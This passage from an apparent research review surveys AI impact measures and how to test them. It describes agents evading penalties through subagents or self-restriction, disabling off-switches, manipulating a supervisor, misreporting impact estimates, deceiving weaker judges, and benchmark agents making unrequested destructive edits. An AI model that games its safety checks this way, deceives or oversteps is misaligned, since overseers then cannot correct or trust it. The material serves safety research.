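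Turner also doubted that equal gains in attainable utility represent equal gains in power. Suppose the maximum attainable utility is 1. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking simple precautions. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people, because the easy gains are gone. The formula gives the harmless improvement an impact of 0.8 and the dangerous one only 0.1.

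Turner's proposed fix divides by something else, namely how much the agent would lose by wasting one step:

λ × max(V(after the action) − V(after nothing), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, nothing))

Here V is how well the agent could do at its own task, which the formula uses in place of the auxiliary goals. The formula leaves out any reward from the step itself and includes only gains in ability. Suppose the agent could earn 0.900 after doing nothing and 0.901 after its best action, which brings no immediate reward. If we ignore one step of discounting, the numerator and denominator are both 0.001, so the penalty is λ. The old formula would have made it about 0.001λ.

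The penalty therefore no longer shrinks as the agent gains power. But the fraction now measures how close an action comes to the best one available, and depends little on the size of the gain. A best action that adds 0.001 and one that adds 0.09 both receive a penalty of about λ. Turner mentions that the penalty is generally no higher than λ, which conflicts with Armstrong and Levinstein's advice not to cap it.

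Turner tried the new formula on the grid with the off-switch. With the earlier version that learned without a model, the agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, while with the new one it did so only at a λ of 0.125 or less. This is an improvement, but the grid tests whether an agent avoids shutdown, and the size of the damage doesn't vary.

Krakovna objected that a penalty tied to the agent's own task can miss the largest effects. In one example, an AI earns reward by designing viruses in a laboratory and carelessly lets one escape. The pandemic kills most of humanity but doesn't make the AI better at designing viruses, so it brings no penalty, whereas reading a biology textbook does. Turner agreed that the formula was unsuitable for ordinary side effects. It was meant for very capable agents, whose main danger Turner thought was the pursuit of power. Krakovna doubted this, since a pandemic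 or an accidental nuclear war could destroy the world without anyone taking it over.

### Handing the work to a helper

The size of a penalty can also depend on who does the damage. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong shows that an agent may escape a penalty by building a subagent, a helper that acts in its place.

In the main example, a robot on a grid earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a red button pressed, so the measure tracks how soon the robot could make that happen. The robot starts eight steps from the red button. A short route to the blue button passes the red one, while a long, winding corridor never comes within eight steps of it.

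If the baseline is inaction from the start, and the penalty counts only gains in ability, the robot avoids the short route when λ is large. With a discount factor of 0.9, its ability to press the red button is 0.9⁸ = 0.43 at the start and 0.9 when it stands next to the button. On the short route it would therefore receive a penalty of 0.47λ next to the button, so with a large λ it takes the corridor.

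But the robot can also build a helper from nearby parts and send it down the short route. When the helper passes the red button, the robot is still at home, eight steps away, and its own ability to press the button is still 0.43. There is no penalty, because the formula depends on the robot's own ability, which the helper's position doesn't change.

This works only if the robot gives up control. If it could shout "go south" and the helper obeyed, the robot could get the red button pressed in one step, and its ability would rise to 0.9. Designers who wanted to add the helper's abilities to the robot's would first have to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the red button could take the helper's place. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south, and a helper with a fixed program can't turn either.

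The helper isn't completely free. If its route ran over the red button, the robot could get the button pressed just by waiting, so the robot's measured ability to get it pressed would rise as the helper came closer. But the helper only has to avoid pressing the button, which is a much weaker limit than having to avoid becoming able to press it, as the robot must. If the auxiliary goals are supposed to keep the agent from gaining power, the helper can still gain a great deal of power, as long as it doesn't use that power on those particular goals.

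Penalties for losing abilities work better. Suppose there is only one set of legs, and the robot gives them to the helper. It then gets a penalty because it can no longer walk to the red button. It can avoid the penalty by building a helper that obeys orders, but then it can still get the button pressed, which is all the measure requires. Relative reachability, which counts only losses, therefore still works with this baseline. Naiff and Goel add that a helper can still make the agent more powerful, and a powerful agent has more ways to cause damage without losing any of its own abilities.

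If the measure counts both gains and losses, the robot needs a helper that it controls to just the right degree. Armstrong compares the robot to someone who has to keep little cash in their pocket but still be able to get more. They can do both by spending the cash and carrying a bank card.

All of these measures fail with one-step inaction as the baseline. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing at every step. This matches the baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. Only building the helper could bring a penalty, and the robot can avoid that by programming the helper to wait two turns before starting. At the moment of activation, the robot could still walk to the red button unhindered, so its ability hasn't changed.

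| What the penalty is based on | One-step inaction | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of the world, as in the coarse variables | Helper evades it | Helper does not evade it |
| Losses of the agent's own abilities | Helper evades it | Helper does not evade it |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Helper evades it | Helper mostly evades it |

Inaction rollouts, which simulate several steps of doing nothing, close part of the gap. Because the robot really is doing nothing, the helper cannot behave well in the simulation and differently in reality. Once the helper exists, the penalty works much as it would with inaction from the start. If designers simulated some other policy, the robot could program the helper to protect the robot's abilities only while the robot follows that policy, and then never follow it.

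Turner's fix for the scaling problem has a similar loophole. Suppose the robot needs N turns to build a helper that will pursue its task. The robot programs the helper to waste one turn holding the robot back if the helper is finished on time, but to start work at once if it is finished a turn late. At each turn, the robot then expects the same future reward whether it continues building or pauses. The penalty depends on the difference between these expected rewards, so it is zero. Turner accepted this as an open problem but expected a better design to solve it, as had happened with earlier objections.

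All of these are worked examples on a grid, and most have a single auxiliary goal. With 30 goals, the helper would have to keep the robot's ability to pursue each one roughly unchanged, which is much harder. Armstrong replies that a capable agent has far more options than a robot on a grid and would be better than a person at finding such tricks. The helper also only needs to bring the penalty below what the agent would incur by doing the work itself. In *Appendix*, an earlier post on how a subagent could become powerful, the helper keeps the penalty very low by promising to obey certain requests that the agent could make in theory but never will.

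The agent does not strictly need a helper. These penalties depend on what the agent could do in future, so it can lower them by restricting its own options. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the robot disables its ability to turn while walking. It can then walk straight past the red button to the blue one without ever being able to step aside and press the red one. Naiff and Goel suggest that an agent could also persuade a person to do the work.

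## Can a measure be checked before the agent is powerful?

Armstrong found the helper loophole by working through a grid on paper, without an agent that could exploit it. Designers would like to find every such fault this early, because an ordinary trial of a faulty measure on a very capable agent could cause the disaster the measure was meant to prevent. To check a measure, they can try to prove from its definition how an agent with the penalty will behave, test the penalty on weak agents, or try it on a strong agent under conditions that should limit the damage.

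### What a proof can settle

Shah thought Turner's 16 requirements were generally good but too informal to check. In reply, Turner sorted them by how a designer could check them.

| How to check | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Read the design | Works with any goal, values, environment and way of representing the world; penalty grows with size and with irreversibility; no hacks; safe under shutdown; predictably low-impact |
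| Prove it | Agent accepts correction; no offsetting; no interference or scapegoating; agent judges outcomes later as it does now; robustness |
| Use judgement | The idea "clicks"; a computer can calculate it with reasonable resources |

The first group is less obvious than Turner suggests. For example, relative reachability looks sensitive to size but levels off after a few broken vases.

Turner also said that a proof of robustness could show only that the agent won't do strange things that a normal agent without the penalty wouldn't do. Such a proof would rule out tricks for getting round the penalty, but not the damage an ordinary agent does while pursuing its goal.

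Shah wanted more than this, because a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal will search for gaps in every precaution, so a measure that blocks all catastrophes but one may fail. Shah accepted that people probably couldn't prove that a measure blocks every bad outcome, but still wanted that as the requirement. Turner broadly agreed, but complained that Shah's wider criticism seemed unfalsifiable, because people could call any outcome high-impact once they had decided it was a catastrophe.

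Nayebi proves that no program can decide correctly, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, for example by disabling its off-switch. The proof uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program P, one can build an agent that idles while P runs and disables its off-switch if P stops. A checker that could tell whether every such agent ever misbehaves could also tell whether every program stops, so no such checker can exist. Nayebi extends the result to schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, and concludes that none can guarantee safety for an unlimited time.

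Designers can still prove some agents harmless. The theorem covers all possible agents, including those an attacker has rewritten, which is the case Nayebi has in mind. A designer needs a proof for only one agent and can choose a design that makes the proof easier. An agent that always does nothing, for example, is easy to prove harmless.

Checking only a fixed number of steps also helps. Nayebi states that a randomised method can do this in a reasonable time, without the developer having to reveal the model's inner workings. He mentions lengths of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. But such a check doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards. "Safe" in this result also means that the chance of misbehaviour is exactly zero, which trial runs alone can't establish. An agent might misbehave only when it sees one particular password, and even after 3,000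 clean runs, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of misbehaviour is below about 0.1% per run.

Another of Nayebi's theorems covers an agent that acts over many rounds and has an impact penalty as one of its five terms. It limits the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if the agent has learned the five terms with small errors. But its conditions are very restrictive. Each of three safety margins must be larger than

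2Mγ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights on the four safety terms plus the largest possible contribution from the task. One of the margins is smaller than the weight on the impact term. M is more than four times that weight, because it includes the impact weight and three larger ones. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9. To such an agent, a reward one step away is worth less than a ninth of the same reward now.

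The theorem's limit also multiplies the learning errors by a factor that grows with the number of rounds. By our calculation, with γ = 0.1 this factor passes a billion after ten rounds, so the limit is useful only if the errors are extremely small. The proof also shows only that the agent will try to keep the impact term low, so someone still has to check that a low value means a small effect.

### Fourteen cases to work through

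A designer who can't prove a general result can still work out what a measure implies in particular situations. Filan's 2019 *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* describes 14 such situations and the behaviour he would want in each. He hoped this would keep discussion on what agents should do rather than on which principles seem most beautiful. Several of the cases are familiar, such as the vase, the sushi and the pink car. Filan judged that almost all published methods handle the simplest cases correctly.

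In one harder case, an agent has nearly finished building a nuclear power plant but hasn't added the safety features. If it stops now, the plant will start up and leak radiation. A one-step inaction baseline includes that leak, so the measure penalizes the agent for preventing it.

In another example, an agent has to cool a data centre. It can do so normally or by starting an ice age, and both disturb the positions of air molecules equally. A measure based on average conditions in each region could distinguish the two. But in a related case, the agent steers hurricanes into industrial countries to stop their greenhouse gas emissions. The total number of hurricanes stays the same, so a measure that counted only the total would not detect the attack.

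In the hardest case, an agent works out one evening that its supervisor will probably ask for an ice age the next day. It could greatly reduce its impact by manipulating the supervisor into asking it to set the table instead. Filan believed that every published method, in its default form, would encourage this manipulation. A commenter thought that measures with a one-step inaction baseline would mostly avoid it, because that baseline keeps moving. Filan first disagreed, then withdrew his objection after checking how one paper defined the baseline. He admitted that he regularly changed his mind about what systems would do in these cases.

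If a specialist can be unsure what a formula implies in a story with two options, designers can't rely on reasoning alone for an agent with millions of options. They can at least program the simple cases and see what the agent does.

People also disagree about the right answers. Armstrong and Levinstein would let an AI cook whichever ordinary breakfast a voter prefers, even if this happens to swing a close election. Filan was less sure, because an agent that can decide many close calls could steer important features of the world. He compared this case with one where the AI could also change the vote by cooking a "mega-breakfast" that nobody else can make. His instinct was that the AI should make a normal breakfast instead, and he thought this counted against letting it swing the vote in the original case too.

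### Safe in training, unsafe later

Designers can watch how an agent behaves in grid worlds and larger games such as SafeLife, instead of predicting what it will do. But Yudkowsky warns that the same formula can reward different behaviour once the agent understands more of the world.

Suppose a measure is the share of objects in the agent's model that an action affects. A simple robot models 20 objects in the room with the vase. The short path affects ten of them, because shards scatter across the floor, and the detour affects two. With λ = 10, the totals are

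short path: 45 − 10 × 0.5 = 40

detour: 43 − 10 × 0.1 = 42

The robot goes around the vase and passes the test. Later it learns about air currents and gravity, and predicts that either path will slightly affect every object in its model. With the same formula and λ, both paths now have an impact of 1, so the totals are 35 and 33, and the robot breaks the vase. In Yudkowsky's scenario, this change might come only after the agent had become too intelligent for people to shut down.

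A capable agent may also consider unlikely events that a weak one would not. Yudkowsky recalls a proposed penalty whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes, making the penalty enormous. Suppose an agent considers a scenario with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a penalty of 10³⁰. The scenario contributes 10¹⁰ to the expected penalty, far more than a task reward capped at 1, so the agent would spend all its effort on making the scenario even less likely. To avoid this, the penalty must not grow faster than the probability shrinks.

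New options can cause problems even if the agent's model of the world stays the same. An agent that can't edit people's memories has no reason to consider hiding its effects that way. Once it can, a measure based on what people notice may reward it for doing so.

Tests on weak agents therefore give better evidence against a measure than for it. If a penalty makes a simple agent take a customer's sushi, a more capable agent with the same incentive will probably find a way to take it too. But a weak agent may pass a test only because it hasn't found the harmful plan. Yudkowsky would like a measure that gives sensible numbers whether the agent models chess moves, atoms or quantum fields, so that the measure tested in simple worlds would at least be the same one used in the real world.

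### Benchmarks of current agents

Language-model agents are far more capable than the robots in grid worlds, and developers already test them for unwanted changes. OpenAI (2025) listed avoiding actions that destroy data as one of the model-specific safety measures for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. Several benchmarks from 2026 record changes that agents make beyond their instructions.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 coding tasks on which an agent can succeed while causing harm. The researchers began with existing tasks that already had a test for completion. One model made a small, harmless-looking change to the request and wrote a second test for a particular kind of damage. Another model then tried the task without seeing either test. If it completed the task and caused the damage, the researchers kept the task as a candidate. Otherwise, the first model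 revised the request, with up to five attempts in all. From the resulting 1,046 candidates, the researchers selected the 150 that other models rated highest for quality.

In one task, the agent has to append a second file to the first and renumber the lines. Rerunning the script must also not append the same material again. One agent met this condition by emptying the second file, which the user hadn't asked it to change.

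Chen and colleagues then tested four models that they had not used to build the benchmark. On average, the models completed 95% of the tasks, but completed only 37% without causing the damage each task was designed to detect. The share of tasks that a model completed but with damage ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6-Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks on which some agent had already caused damage.

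All four models were stronger than any used to build the benchmark, so faults found with weaker agents can persist in stronger ones. This is encouraging for testing on weak agents, but the method can't find damage that only a stronger agent would think of, which is what Yudkowsky worries about.

These benchmarks test agents, but developers could also use them to test a measure. They would calculate the measure for each recorded run and check whether it is higher for harmful runs than for harmless runs of the same task. A measure of lost abilities might be low when the agent empties the second file, because that file's text survives in the first. Developers would then have to decide whether the measure had missed a harm or the benchmark had exaggerated one.

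*Task Success Is Not Enough* would provide another set of recorded runs. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was 9.4% when the item to be changed stood alone and 22.1% when it was part of a larger structure, such as a recurring meeting or an email thread. People outside the workspace could see the unauthorised changes in 7.6% of all runs.

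Because this benchmark ignores severity, a measure that gave every unauthorised change the same number would do well on it. The results therefore can't show whether a penalty grows with the size of the effect.

Benchmarks can also mix trivial changes with important ones. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. In up to 53% of runs, they altered the working environment, for example by installing software. On file-management tasks, they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs. A leftover draft file is usually a small nuisance, but changing an unrelated file could destroy someone's work. To test whether a measure treats these changes differently, developers would need people to rate the damage as well as count the violations.

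A benchmark's purpose also affects what it counts. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) counts cases where agents pursue a harmful aim nobody gave them, and excludes ordinary mistakes such as clicking the wrong button. An impact measure should penalise both kinds of behaviour if they delete the same files.

Any such test covers only the actions it records, so *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) requires a benchmark to log every route by which an agent could go beyond its instructions. Logging every route is manageable for a coding agent in a closed test environment, but much harder for an agent that can talk to people.

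Even perfect results would leave some risk. If an agent completed all 150 of Chen and colleagues' tasks without harm, and future tasks were like these, developers could be 95% confident only that the rate of harm was below about 2%. That might be acceptable if the harm were a misplaced file, but not if a single occurrence would be catastrophic.

### Turning the penalty down

At some point, designers have to try the measure on a capable agent. They could begin with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it in small steps until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might still do nothing after a million steps, and that the next step might skip the useful range and land on a dangerous setting.

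Suppose an agent must choose between doing nothing, carrying out a useful plan and causing a disaster. The useful plan has a task reward of 0.7 and an impact of 1. The disaster earns the maximum reward of 1 and has an impact greater than 1. The useful plan beats doing nothing when λ is below 0.7, but the agent will choose it only if it also beats the disaster.

| Impact of the disaster | Values of λ at which the agent chooses the useful plan |
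|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 to 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 1.2 | None |

If designers start at λ = 0.8 and halve it each time, they are safe in the first case, because the agent chooses the useful plan at the next setting, 0.4. In the second case, 0.4 is already too low and the agent causes the disaster. In the third case, smaller steps wouldn't help, because the agent goes straight from doing nothing to causing the disaster at about 0.83.

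Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020) in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, proves conditions under which there is enough room between the useful and dangerous settings of λ. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in reward by at least 0.3. Designers can then find a λ at which the agent picks a reasonable plan, and they would have to divide it by at least 3 before the agent could pick a catastrophe. They can calculate this without listing all the agent's plans.

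They do need to know that catastrophes really score ten times as high, and Turner accepts that their reasons for believing this will be informal. Some measures can't provide such a gap. With relative reachability, breaking one of ten vases has an impact of 0.5 and no impact can exceed 1, so no disaster could have more than twice the impact of a plan that breaks one vase.

Choosing the starting value is also a problem, because whether a λ of 1 is strict or lenient depends on the units of impact. Turner suggests starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it in steps of the same size. Designers could instead adjust λ while the agent runs, but something would have to judge whether the agent had gone too far.

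### Bait for a broken measure

Another proposal, from 2018, aims to expose a bad measure while the agent is still likely to fail. The agent normally earns a reward between 0 and 1, but gets a much larger reward, R, called the honeypot, for one forbidden act with a huge impact, such as blowing up the moon. The agent keeps its reward only if the measure gives its plan an impact below 1.

If the measure works, blowing up the moon always has an impact above 1, so the agent never tries. If the measure has a loophole, a plan that uses it and succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of p × R. The agent will prefer this plan to any ordinary one once p exceeds 1/R. With R = 1,000, it will try as soon as it finds a plan with more than a 0.1% chance of success. A plan with a chance that low will almost certainly fail, and the agent's designers will learn that the measure is broken.

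The agent has to be short-sighted, caring only about rewards in the next few steps, because otherwise it might wait until it had a better plan. Its abilities must also grow gradually. If its best chance of success rises by at most a factor of ten at each step, the first plan it tries will have at most a 1% chance. But if the chance jumps from one in a million to 90%, the first attempt will probably succeed. One suggestion in the proposal is to limit how much the agent can observe at each step, so that it can't learn too much at once.

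Commenters objected that the agent might find it easier to fake evidence that the moon has blown up than to blow it up, whether or not the impact measure works. Designers who saw strange behavior couldn't be sure whether the measure had failed. Commenters also objected that the agent might build a more powerful helper that behaves well for the few steps the agent cares about and causes a disaster afterwards. Finally, if the agent does nothing, designers don't learn why, or how the measure would work under the ordinary rule that subtracts the penalty from the reward.

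A more worrying objection is that a nearly perfect measure could make the test more dangerous. Its few loopholes would be hard to find, so the agent would be very capable by the time it found one. The test's inventor replied that the first attempt would still be likely to fail, whenever it came. But the danger also depends on which step is likely to fail. Suppose a plan to destroy the moon has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The agent might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past its operators and the same chance of then destroying the moon. Alternatively, it might have a 50% chance of getting past them and a 1 in 500,000 chance of then destroying the moon, which would be a much more dangerous way to discover a loophole. The inventor expected that a large enough R would make the agent try while both steps were still likely to fail.

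One critic pointed out that a plan could also have a tiny chance of destroying the moon and a 99% chance of causing human extinction on the way. The critic suggested a safer honeypot, a button that sets off a ton of TNT in a desert. Pressing the button would be much easier than faking the explosion, and a good measure should forbid pressing it. If the agent pressed it, designers would know the measure had failed, and the damage would be small. But a measure could detect an explosion in a desert and still miss a slow poison, so designers would need a different honeypot for each kind of harm they wanted to test.

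## Does judging impact require a judge as capable as the agent?

Lowering λ in small steps and baiting an agent with a button in a desert both require someone to judge whether the agent's actions were harmful. This is easy when the agent breaks a vase. But if the agent plans much better than its operators, they may be unable to judge its actions, and then nobody can confirm that the agent's estimate of its own impact is right or that λ is high enough.

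### Effects that only the agent can foresee

Naiff and Goel raise this problem for designers who lower λ until the agent does something useful. The agent may know of long-term effects that its operators don't foresee, so the operators may think the agent is still in the safe range after it has left.

Suppose an agent manages farms, its task reward can't exceed 1, and λ is 0.5. It starts using a new pesticide, which earns a reward of 0.9 and has an impact of 1.5 by the agent's own estimate. The total is 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, which beats doing nothing. The harvest improves in the first year and nothing seems wrong, so the operators record 0.5 as a safe setting. But most of the 1.5 comes from an effect 15 years away, when the insects that pollinate the region's fruit trees will die out. The agent forecast this harm correctly and the measure counted it, but the operators still chose a bad setting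 because they didn't know which effects made up the 1.5.

They could ask the agent. Naiff and Goel connect this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer, which Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021. Suppose people train the agent to explain its impact estimates and reward the explanations they judge correct. The agent could learn to state what it predicts or what a careful person would conclude. Both earn the same reward on every question that people can check. They differ on questions like the one about the insects, where a careful person would conclude that the pesticide does no lasting harm.

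A more capable judge might assess impact more accurately, but people would then have to trust that judge. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a measure based on many utility functions and suggest that the AI itself or another superintelligence could choose them. But an AI whose plan would poison rivers has a reason to leave out every function that depends on rivers. If another superintelligence chooses the functions, designers must already have built one they can trust.

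This is less risky than it sounds. The penalty is the largest difference the AI makes under any function in the set, so adding a function can never lower it. Designers can add their own functions without understanding the rest of the set, and a poor addition only makes the AI more cautious. The danger is that the set lacks a function it needs and nobody thinks to add it.

### Plans that people cannot follow

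Yudkowsky thinks that people couldn't check a very capable AI's plans even if it answered every question, because the plans' consequences depend on a world that people only partly understand. He argues that if people can foresee everything an AI's plan will do, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. He gives the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even if nobody deceived them and the design was accurate in every detail, they wouldn't see why cold air comes out, because they don't know the physics it depends on.

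In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that human concepts may be too limited to guide a superintelligent AI, even one that does what people ask. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't conceive of, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to kill them there. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they could not have ruled this out. In another story, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

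In a third story, the humans must leave the ant hills as they are but may do what they like elsewhere. They cover Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy, all to keep the ants safe. Conitzer doesn't apply this story to impact measures, but it shows how such a measure could miss an enormous change. If ants had listed variables to hold steady, they might have included the shape of the hill, the distance to food and the number of living ants, none of which changes when humans settle another planet.

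It is less clear that the ants in this story lose anything they care about. They also have no concept of infectious disease, but a deadly fungus would still lower the number of living ants. A variable can reflect a harm without describing its cause. People's limited concepts therefore impair their forecasts more than their list of variables, although the list will still omit anything they would value only if they understood it.

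Conitzer limits the argument to AI that is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. It may not apply to an AI that is far ahead of people in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, but behind in others. Conitzer accepts that such an AI could still kill everyone, and that methods for preventing this are worth studying even if they would not work on a true superintelligence.

### The item ranked 1,000th

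People may also run out of time, even if they could judge any single effect correctly. Yudkowsky's ten reviewers, from the comments on *Low impact*, can make 440 checks a day, and only 40 of those are detailed. If the agent gives them a new list every day, with the most likely catastrophes at the top, they never reach the item ranked 1,000th. Getting that far down the list each day would take 23 reviewers doing quick checks or 250 doing detailed ones.

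Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve the underlying problem. The agent in this example has noticed the catastrophic effect but ranks it low, because it can't tell that effect from hundreds of harmless ones. For this reason, Yudkowsky expects any check strict enough to catch disasters to produce a huge number of false alarms. The agent knows too little in this example, whereas in the pesticide example the operators did.

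However, the agent's ranking doesn't have to be very precise. If a plan has 100,000 effects, the ten reviewers will see the catastrophe as long as the agent puts it in the top 0.44%. They must also recognise it, perhaps from a quick check.

Reviewers already have trouble with current agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that developers can't list every possible sequence of actions to test beforehand. It recommends closer supervision while the agent runs, which gives reviewers more information but takes more of their time.

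Other AI systems could do some of the checking. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested this with four sizes of the language model Qwen-2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each size served as both agent and judge, making 16 pairs. For each size of agent, the judges had to tell 200 deceptive records from 200 honest ones. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and the small judges did worst. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help the judges, because the agents' false accounts were coherent.

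When the researchers combined the judges with formal verification, accuracy stayed above 90% for every size of agent, and even the smallest judge did well against the largest agent. A weak judge can therefore oversee a stronger agent when someone can turn the question into formal checks. This is possible for checking whether an agent's report matches the record of its actions, but much harder for predicting what a pesticide will do in 15 years.

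### Whether checking is easier than planning

Christiano disagrees that a judge has to be as capable as the agent. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he argues that verifying good work is much easier than producing it in practically every area of research and development. Many people who couldn't design a computer chip can test how well one works, and many physicists who would never have come up with general relativity can see that it explains the observations.

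Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, suggests in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that this belief explains most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI. Critics point out that the hard part of checking is often knowing what to ask. A customer can see that a program runs but may not think to ask whether anyone will be able to modify it later. Subtle errors can also survive expert scrutiny. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map until one of them found a flaw 11 years later. Kempe's mistake was honest, but an agent could hide a flaw on purpose to mislead people.

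Impact measures need a particularly difficult kind of check because, unlike the claim that a chip runs fast, the claim that a plan has no other important effects is about everything that might follow from it. Similarly, anyone can check a completed sudoku grid in a minute, but showing that the puzzle has no other solution requires working through the alternatives.

A claim that a plan has some harmful effect can be much easier to check than a claim that it has none. Designers could therefore reward a second AI for finding large effects that the agent's estimate leaves out, and people would check only what it finds. The second AI would have to be roughly as capable as the agent, but people wouldn't have to trust any of its claims. If it found nothing, though, they couldn't be sure whether the plan was harmless, the second AI had missed something, or the two AIs were cooperating.

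### What a weaker judge can still do

Naiff and Goel's reasons for learning impact from people also provide two replies to the objection. People may find it easier to judge how large an effect is than how good it is, and a judge who overestimates impact makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

The point about size helps only after people know what the effect is. People who disagree about farming policy would still agree that wiping out the region's pollinators is a large effect, but the operators didn't know the pesticide would do that.

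Safe overestimates help more, because a judge can give a high number to any plan they can't follow, without forecasting anything. An operator who can't work out how the new pesticide affects insects would rate it as high-impact, and the agent would have to use a familiar one. The rule limits the agent to plans that people understand, which Yudkowsky thinks are too weak for the most important jobs. In Conitzer's story, a similar rule leaves the ants without their antifungal. This limit may be acceptable if the agent has one bounded job and people can follow some way of doing it.

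The rule also requires people to notice when they don't understand. Someone in the thirteenth century might follow every joint and pipe in the air conditioner, conclude that it was a harmless metal box, and give it a low impact score.

### Letting the agent do the estimating

Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables don't require a human judge with the agent's foresight, because the agent estimates the penalty itself. People choose the variables but don't have to measure or forecast them. If the farm agent's variables included the region's fruit harvest in each of the next 30 years, the agent would have to count the effect of losing the pollinators, even though nobody had thought of insects. Better forecasting can let an agent plan more harmful actions, but it also makes the agent include more of the harm in its penalty.

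This makes the agent its own judge, so the judge is as capable as the agent. The question is then whether the agent reports its impact honestly. If the penalty is part of what the agent is trying to minimise, it gains nothing by reporting a false number, and it could cheat only by altering its own predictor. But designers might instead ask a trained model for its estimate and block any plan above 1. If the model has some other goal, it can get a plan with an impact of 500 approved by reporting 0.5.

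Designers can partly test the agent's honesty by comparing its forecasts with what happens. If it gives each of 1,000 events a 90% chance, about 900 of them should occur. But the penalty also depends on a forecast of the world in which the agent never started, and that world never exists. Designers could switch the agent off on randomly chosen days to see what happens without it. This might reveal a false forecast about tomorrow's electricity use, but not one about a fruit harvest in 15 years. An agent could also forecast honestly for years and lie only when it had a lot to gain.

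### Many weak scorers and an adjustable penalty

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati propose a method that doesn't need an accurate forecast from anyone. It combines ratings from many scorers, who may be much weaker than the agent, and changes λ whenever harm occurs.

At each step, the agent has several possible actions and gives each a score U for how well it serves the agent's goal. One option is a safe default, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to a person. Every scorer rates every option, and the penalty for an action a is

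d(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(default)|

where qᵢ is the rating from scorer i. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of U − λ × d. This is the attainable utility penalty with ratings in place of attainable utilities. A scorer can be a small language model, a hand-written rule or anything else that produces a number. The scorers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, as long as their ratings change when an action departs from the default.

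Suppose five scorers each give the default 8 out of 10. They give a bold action 3, 8, 7, 8 and 4, so its penalty is 5 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 10. They give a mild action 8, 7, 8, 8 and 8, so its penalty is 1.

| Option | U | d | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold action | 9 | 10 | **8** | 4 | −31 |
| Mild action | 7 | 1 | 6.9 | **6.5** | 3 |
| Default | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

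After each step, the method adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target)

Harm is a number from 0 to 1, the target is the average harm that designers will accept, and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a step with a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A harmless step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so 19 harmless steps offset one harmful step, and λ stays level only when one step in 20 is harmful. When harm is more frequent than that, λ rises and pushes the agent towards the default, and when it is less frequent, λ falls and the agent takes more risks.

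Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first n steps is at most

target + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is the value at which the agent always chooses the default. If every step were like the one in the table, λ* would be 3. Starting from λ = 0, the limit would be 36% after 100 steps, 8.1% after 1,000 and 5.3% after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. But the proof assumes that the default is always harmless, that the scorers' ratings distinguish every other action from it at least slightly, and that someone correctly observes the harm after each step.

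### Results in adventure games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which players choose between getting ahead and behaving ethically. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose from about five actions at each step. Five scorers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the actions for harm, honesty, respect for other people's autonomy, fairness and loyalty. The games have no option to do nothing, so the default was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and any additional violations counted as harm. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

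| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
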